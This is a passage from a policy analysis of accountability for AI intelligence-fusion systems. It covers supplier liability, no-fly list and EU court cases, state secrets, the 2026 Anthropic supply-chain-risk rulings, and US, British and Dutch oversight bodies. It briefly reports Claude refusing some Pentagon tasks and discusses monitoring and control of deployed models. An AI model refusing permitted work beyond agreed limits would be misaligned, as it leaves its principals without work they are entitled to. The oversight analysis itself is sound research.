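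Suppliers are the natural candidates to answer for defects, because they know the software best and can repair it for every customer at once. But a defect is hard to define in a product that is expected to be wrong some of the time. One warehouse that was rated at 0.69 and turned out to be empty does not prove a defect, and a fair test of calibration can take years. On Sparrow's reasoning, a supplier can also pass responsibility to the buyer by disclosing a long list of limitations. An agency can partly prevent this by writing testable promises into the contract, such as that a copied report will not change the output, but it must still answer for faults caused by its own data or settings.

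Under the fourth proposal, one named official answers for the system throughout its life, including its accreditation, its updates and any new uses. This directly addresses the problem of many hands, because the forum always knows whom to call first. It could also build in a crumple zone, since an official without the budget or rank to suspend the system would mainly serve to take the blame when it fails. Officials also change jobs, and systems move between organizations, as Maven did when it passed from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office, so a successor may inherit a model she would never have approved.

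The four proposals are compatible, since each covers a different act, and an agency probably needs all of them. Dividing the duties leaves gaps, however. When an informant turns out to be a fabricator, someone has to tell the commander who is about to act on his story, and that task could belong to the data owner, the analyst or the head of assessment. The agency should assign such tasks by name before it deploys the system, and one forum should be able to question everyone involved, including the supplier. The named official is the most useful addition, provided she can switch the system off without asking the commanders who depend on it. Anyone who refuses her that power should answer for the system instead.

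## What law and oversight bodies require

No existing forum can question everyone who contributes to an assessment. The law lets affected people, courts, inspectors and legislatures ask for different things, and secrecy limits each of them differently. Few of the rules mention fusion systems. Most concern weapons, watchlists, police databases or credit scores, so it is often uncertain how far they apply to fusion systems.

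### What an affected person can demand

The lawsuits over the American no-fly list are the best public record of people contesting a secret assessment. Officials combine sources to predict who will be a threat and put those people on the list, and airlines then refuse to carry them. A person flagged by a fusion system would face the same obstacles, although the cases don't concern learned models.

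Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was on the no-fly list because an FBI agent had filled in a form the wrong way round in November 2004. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport two months later. Anyone with access to the form could have spotted the mistake quickly, but the agent discovered it only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. In 2014, after eight years of litigation, a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

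At that time, the government answered complaints with a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the traveller was listed. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. She required the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, give reasons specific enough to answer, and consider their evidence. It could protect secrets by writing unclassified summaries or by showing material to lawyers with security clearance. In 2015 the government changed its procedure for citizens and permanent residents:

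| What the traveller wants | What she can get |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that she is on the list | Yes, if an airline has refused to carry her and she applies |
| The criterion she is said to meet | Yes, if she asks again |
| The facts behind the judgement | An unclassified summary, as far as the government thinks security allows, and sometimes none |
| The original reports | No |
| A hearing at which she can question witnesses | No |

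In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court found this procedure sufficient for the four plaintiffs. They had argued that such predictions are highly prone to error, but the court did not require the government to show how often its predictions come true.

Even a short unclassified summary can help a traveller contest her listing. If it says that she met a certain man in Khartoum, she can prove that she was in Oregon that week. But if the agency listed her because a machine-learning model gave her a high score, an honest official might be able to write only "your travel resembles that of couriers," which she could not rebut.

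Later rulings have been mixed. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court held that people on the much larger terrorism watchlist, who can usually still fly but face long searches and delays, had not lost enough to be owed a better procedure. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), however, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not end a lawsuit merely by taking the plaintiff off the no-fly list and promising not to relist him on the information it then had. The suit could continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct. None of this helps foreigners abroad, whom the 2015 procedure does not cover.

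The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. If a police force uses the same fusion software to investigate burglaries, the Act covers that use, although its main duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

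European data protection law offers a more useful idea, that calculating a score can itself count as a decision. In case C-634/21 (2023), a German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision about her. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise she could not get an explanation from either of them, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

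The same gap exists between the company or office that runs a fusion model and the officer who accepts its output. In case C-203/22 (2025), the Court added that the explanation must describe clearly how the system used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide how much the person may see. These rulings don't bind an intelligence agency, because the regulation they interpret doesn't apply to national security. They also protect only people who were the subject of a decision, so a person who was only watched might never learn of the score.

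Britain is unusual in applying a right to an explanation to its intelligence services. Under Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, if a service applies the results of its data processing to a person, that person can ask for "knowledge of the reasoning underlying the processing". The service can refuse if national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that it does, subject to appeal. Suspects will seldom get an answer, but the right means that a British service should be able to state its reasoning to somebody.

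### What a court can demand

A judge may be able to see information that the affected person cannot. In case C-817/19 (2022), the EU Court of Justice considered passenger name records, the booking data that airlines give to governments. National units compare these records with databases and with criteria for suspicious travel that officials set in advance. In 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six of the automated matches they checked by hand were false.

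The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It reasoned that criteria a machine keeps changing are not set beforehand, as the legislation requires. It also reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why an opaque program had flagged a passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the result, for instance as discriminatory. The Court also required a person to review each match individually before anyone acts on it. A passenger need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but must be able to understand how they work. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. The passenger must have that opportunity too, except where state security is at stake.

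It is unclear how this applies to a learned model that stays fixed between releases. Because such a model does not change its own weights, the textual objection is much weaker, provided people review each version. The objection about redress remains if nobody can explain a match. An additive model that lists each feature's contribution would be easier to defend than a large network, but the Luxembourg court has not considered either.

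The ruling applies to intelligence agencies only when they use these records, and the Court barred Belgium from letting its services use them for their general work. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but in 2020 the Court held that EU law applies when a state makes telephone and internet companies process or hand over customers' data. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it allowed automated analysis of such data only when a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security, uses reliable criteria and has a person check each positive result. These rulings do not cover an agency that intercepts a signal with its own antenna. The agency must still comply with national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose privacy protections also apply to intelligence services.

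On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg analyse their combined databases automatically. Hesse was already using Palantir software for this. The court reasoned that combining files intrudes on privacy because it uses data for a purpose other than the one for which the police collected it, and because it can reveal things that no single file contains. For example, a witness to a burglary could become a person of interest because a program linked her phone to a suspect's.

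How serious the intrusion is depends on which data and methods the law allows. The court was especially wary of learning systems, because their results may become hard for people to trace. It was equally wary of software from private companies or other states, which carries a risk of hidden manipulation or access. A far-reaching analysis therefore requires a threat to important interests, such as life or liberty, that is already specific enough to identify. Both laws allowed overly broad analysis without sufficient cause. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

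The ruling does not bind the intelligence services directly, since it concerned police laws, but the constitutional right behind it also applies to them. In 2020 the same court had struck down part of a law on data mining in a counter-terrorism database shared by the police and the intelligence services. German intelligence services may watch people earlier than the police may, because the services cannot arrest anyone. A future court could accept that as a reason for a lower threshold, while limiting what the services may pass to the police.

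American courts have less access in practice because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and should avoid reading the document if the claim is convincing without it. The Court upheld the claim in *Reynolds* without reading the report, which became public decades later and described maintenance failures and little that looked secret.

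If the judge accepts the secrecy claim, the case can go on without the evidence. But the judge dismisses the case if the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secret, if the defendant cannot defend itself without the secret, or if any trial would risk revealing it. The government can therefore win a civil case while keeping the secret. This is harsher than the rule in criminal trials, where the government may have to drop a charge if it will not disclose evidence the defence needs.

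Two journalists tested these limits in a case involving SKYNET. The slides had named Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief, as a probable courier, and he sued to have his name taken off any American kill list. In 2018 a judge dismissed his claim because a high score from SKYNET didn't show that officials had put him on such a list. She let the other journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, proceed with his claim. Kareem, an American, said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria. The judge dismissed his case in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege. An appeals court ended it in 2021 on a different ground, finding that he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American.

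The judge's distinction between a score and a decision was reasonable on the evidence. But a person cannot show how officials used his score without documents that only the government holds. Zaidan had more evidence than almost anyone, because someone had leaked his score.

### Suing the government or the supplier

Suppose the families of the two workers killed in the grain warehouse sue for negligence. The U.S. government can be sued only if it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over many negligent acts by federal employees, but not over policy choices, wartime combat by the military or injuries suffered abroad. A strike on a foreign warehouse would probably fall under at least two of these exceptions. The Pentagon can make condolence payments, but the families can't compel it to.

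They might sue the software company instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the case of a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected contractors from claims about a design if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

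Learned models fit the first condition badly. An agency may specify that a model must detect 90% of launchers, but nobody at the agency specifies the weights, and a fault in the weights is arguably the supplier's. The third condition encourages suppliers to disclose risks, which improves safety unless the warnings are too vague to use.

The families would face another barrier in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 had sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected both claims. It held that the exception for wartime combat protected the government, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers over the same events would defeat the exception's purpose. A company that supplies a fusion system for strikes would rely on this case. Its position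 would be weaker if it had broken the contract or ignored instructions, because the government would not have chosen the conduct that caused the harm.

A supplier can also avoid having to answer a lawsuit when the government invokes the state secrets privilege. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that a Boeing subsidiary had helped to plan the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government joined the case and invoked the privilege, and an appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five.

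### What a supplier's contract settles

Because lawsuits so seldom get far enough for a court to examine the facts, the contract matters a great deal. It can settle who may test a model, who keeps old versions and what the customer may use the model for. The question of permitted use led to the main legal dispute of 2026.

A Pentagon strategy memo in January, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and told officials to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, said in a court filing that the department had used Claude under a special usage policy since March 2025 and began to demand "all lawful uses" that September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply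 chain label*. The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
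| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending in late November |

The first court's permanent block therefore removed only one of the two labels. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the other still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the department, but not out of the rest of the government.

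In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

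The deciding question in the D.C. Circuit case was whether the supplier had to have a bad motive. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design and operation, whatever the company's reasons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

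The facts about control were less clear than the ruling may suggest. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. It also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

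Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review) advises that contractors have to treat the designation as binding until the full court takes the case.

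The majority's reading could affect the accuracy of Claude's summaries and assessments, although accuracy was not at issue in either case. If a supplier finds that its model is unreliable at judging intentions from a single informant and trains it to decline such questions, then on the majority's reading the supplier has altered the product's function. A department that wanted the answer might call this a risk. The supplier can protect itself by getting the limit into the contract before delivery. It would also be wise to have the model display a warning rather than refuse.

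A ban on a model can also make past assessments harder to review. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. If Claude drafted a summary in January, an inquiry the following year may be unable to rerun the version that wrote it, because the removal order makes it less likely that anyone kept that version.

Since June, a presidential memorandum has required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is mainly meant to keep systems running. It should also help auditors, because an agency that approves every material change will know which version it was using. However, the clause doesn't require anyone to keep old versions.

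### What an inspector can demand

An inspector can usually see more than a plaintiff, but needs a rule to check the agency against. In the United States, the main rule changed in 2026. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, came with a detailed governance framework for agencies. The framework required risk assessments, realistic testing, trained human overseers and yearly inventories for "high-impact" uses, and it banned some uses altogether. One ban, which applied directly to fusion, prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers.

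On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This appears to have ended the ban on unlabelled machine analysis, in the same month that NGA planned to start distributing fully machine-generated products. Directive 203 still requires analysts to describe their sources and methods, which should lead to similar disclosure wherever the directive applies.

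NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines all four requirements, but they do not include explaining an output. A system could perform consistently, follow instructions and respond to correction even if nobody could find out how it weighed an informant's report against an image.

The accountability clause is also narrow. Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The clause does not cover a wrong but unbiased judgement about a warehouse. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, which is standard for such documents.

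| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Testing | Human review | Inventory | Named official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Rescinded | Yes, for high-impact uses | Yes, for high-impact uses | Yes, every year | Chief AI officer in each agency |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | Yes, in general terms | No general duty | None in the memorandum itself | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties |
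| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | In force as far as is publicly known; update overdue | Yes, for weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | No | Senior officials approve certain weapons |
| Responsible AI memo (2021) | Guidance only | Encouraged | Oversight encouraged | No | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | In force | Not its focus | No general duty | No | One accountable leader for each priority project |

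NSPM-11 left many details to later documents. A policy for AI in national security systems was due by 3 September and standard testing methods by 3 October. The policy must include reporting requirements and should resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules include inventories, so a duty to keep them may return. The memorandum doesn't require publication of the policy, and it orders a classified annex, so outsiders may never know what an inspector is checking.

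The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The administration argues that the earlier rules slowed adoption without making anyone safer. Without published test results under either set of rules, there is no good way to compare them.

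The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2024, which a memorandum cannot repeal, has some of the most useful text. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on how agencies monitor a model's performance, when they should retrain or retire it, how they enforce performance targets in contracts, and how auditors should examine it. This is close to what the technical checks need. But the Act leaves the standard to the Director, so an agency could comply with a weak one. The intelligence community's directive on AI, number 505, predates NSPM-11, which requires agencies to bring all such guidance into line.

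The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be tested realistically and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A fusion system that only recommends targets is not a weapon, so the strictest reviews don't apply to it, even though its recommendation may decide what a weapon hits. The policy dates to 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and there has been no public report of a new version since.

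On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ, most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow six tenets from the 2021 memo. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

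Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the other 290, and some were at an early stage. The answers also came from the officials who run the projects, which if anything makes the three "don't know" replies more worrying, because an inquiry would question the same officials. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than a formal instruction. The GAO can therefore recommend that the Pentagon follow them, but a project that ignores them breaks no rule.

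Britain gives its Investigatory Powers Commissioner more power over individual cases. A minister and a judge who works with the Commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants, and the Commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies afterwards. Agencies must provide any document or information the Commissioner requires and help with access to their systems. If the Commissioner finds a serious error that has caused someone significant harm, he must tell that person, provided this is in the public interest.

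The Commissioner's best-known finding, made public in 2019, concerned data rather than models. MI5, the domestic security service, had kept intercepted material in systems without proper controls on copying and deletion. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints against the agencies, ruled in 2023 that MI5 had broken the law for years. Anyone can complain to the Tribunal without first proving that an agency watched them, which avoids the problem that defeated Zaidan's case. But the Tribunal can examine secret evidence without the complainant present, and someone who loses usually learns only that it made no determination in their favour. That could mean the agency watched them lawfully or did not watch them.

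These powers would let the Commissioner ask how a model weighed its sources, at least where the answer is relevant to whether an intrusion was lawful and proportionate. An assessment based on lawfully collected material could be badly wrong and still fall outside his remit.

The Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 bars the services from taking measures against a person solely on the basis of automated data analysis results. It also gives them a duty of care for the quality of their data processing, which expressly includes algorithms and models. The review committee, the CTIVD, has direct access to the services' files and systems and can question staff under oath. Its complaints branch can order a service to stop an investigation or destroy data.

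In a 2022 report, the CTIVD examined tools that automatically search and combine information from the internet. Some gave the services access to billions of records, including leaked personal data. The committee concluded that the law's general permission to consult open sources was not a clear enough basis for intrusion on this scale, and that the services had not assessed the tools properly before using them. It could reach these conclusions because it was able to inspect the tools. The duty of care would also let it ask for error rates, which very few of the other rules described here allow.

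A familiar weakness of the ban on acting "solely" on automated results is that an officer who spends twenty seconds on each case has formally added a human decision. The Dutch committee can check how the officer reached that decision, but a plaintiff reading the law cannot.

### What a legislature can demand

American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and cut a programme's budget. They can therefore ask for a secret system's error rate and make the answer a condition of its funding, which no plaintiff can do. But their staffs are small, and they must know a system exists before they can ask about it.

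Two notification duties help with oversight, but both concern weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice when the Pentagon waives the directive's procedures. Extending a fusion model from steering satellites to recommending targets would trigger neither duty, although it might matter more than many changes to a weapon.

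A single member of Congress can do much less. On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its new version of the directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The questions are now on record, but the secretary can decline to answer them unless a committee takes them up.

Other parliaments face limits too. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can request information from the agencies, but ministers can withhold some of it, and the committee can mostly examine only operations that have ended. In the Netherlands, the oversight body CTIVD publishes its reports and can send secret findings to a closed parliamentary committee, whose members then start from the work of inspectors who have seen the system.

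Legislatures can also change who has to report. A bill in the US Senate would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. At present, Congress would normally learn of a fault in a fusion model from the department that bought it, which may not know of the fault or may not want to disclose it.
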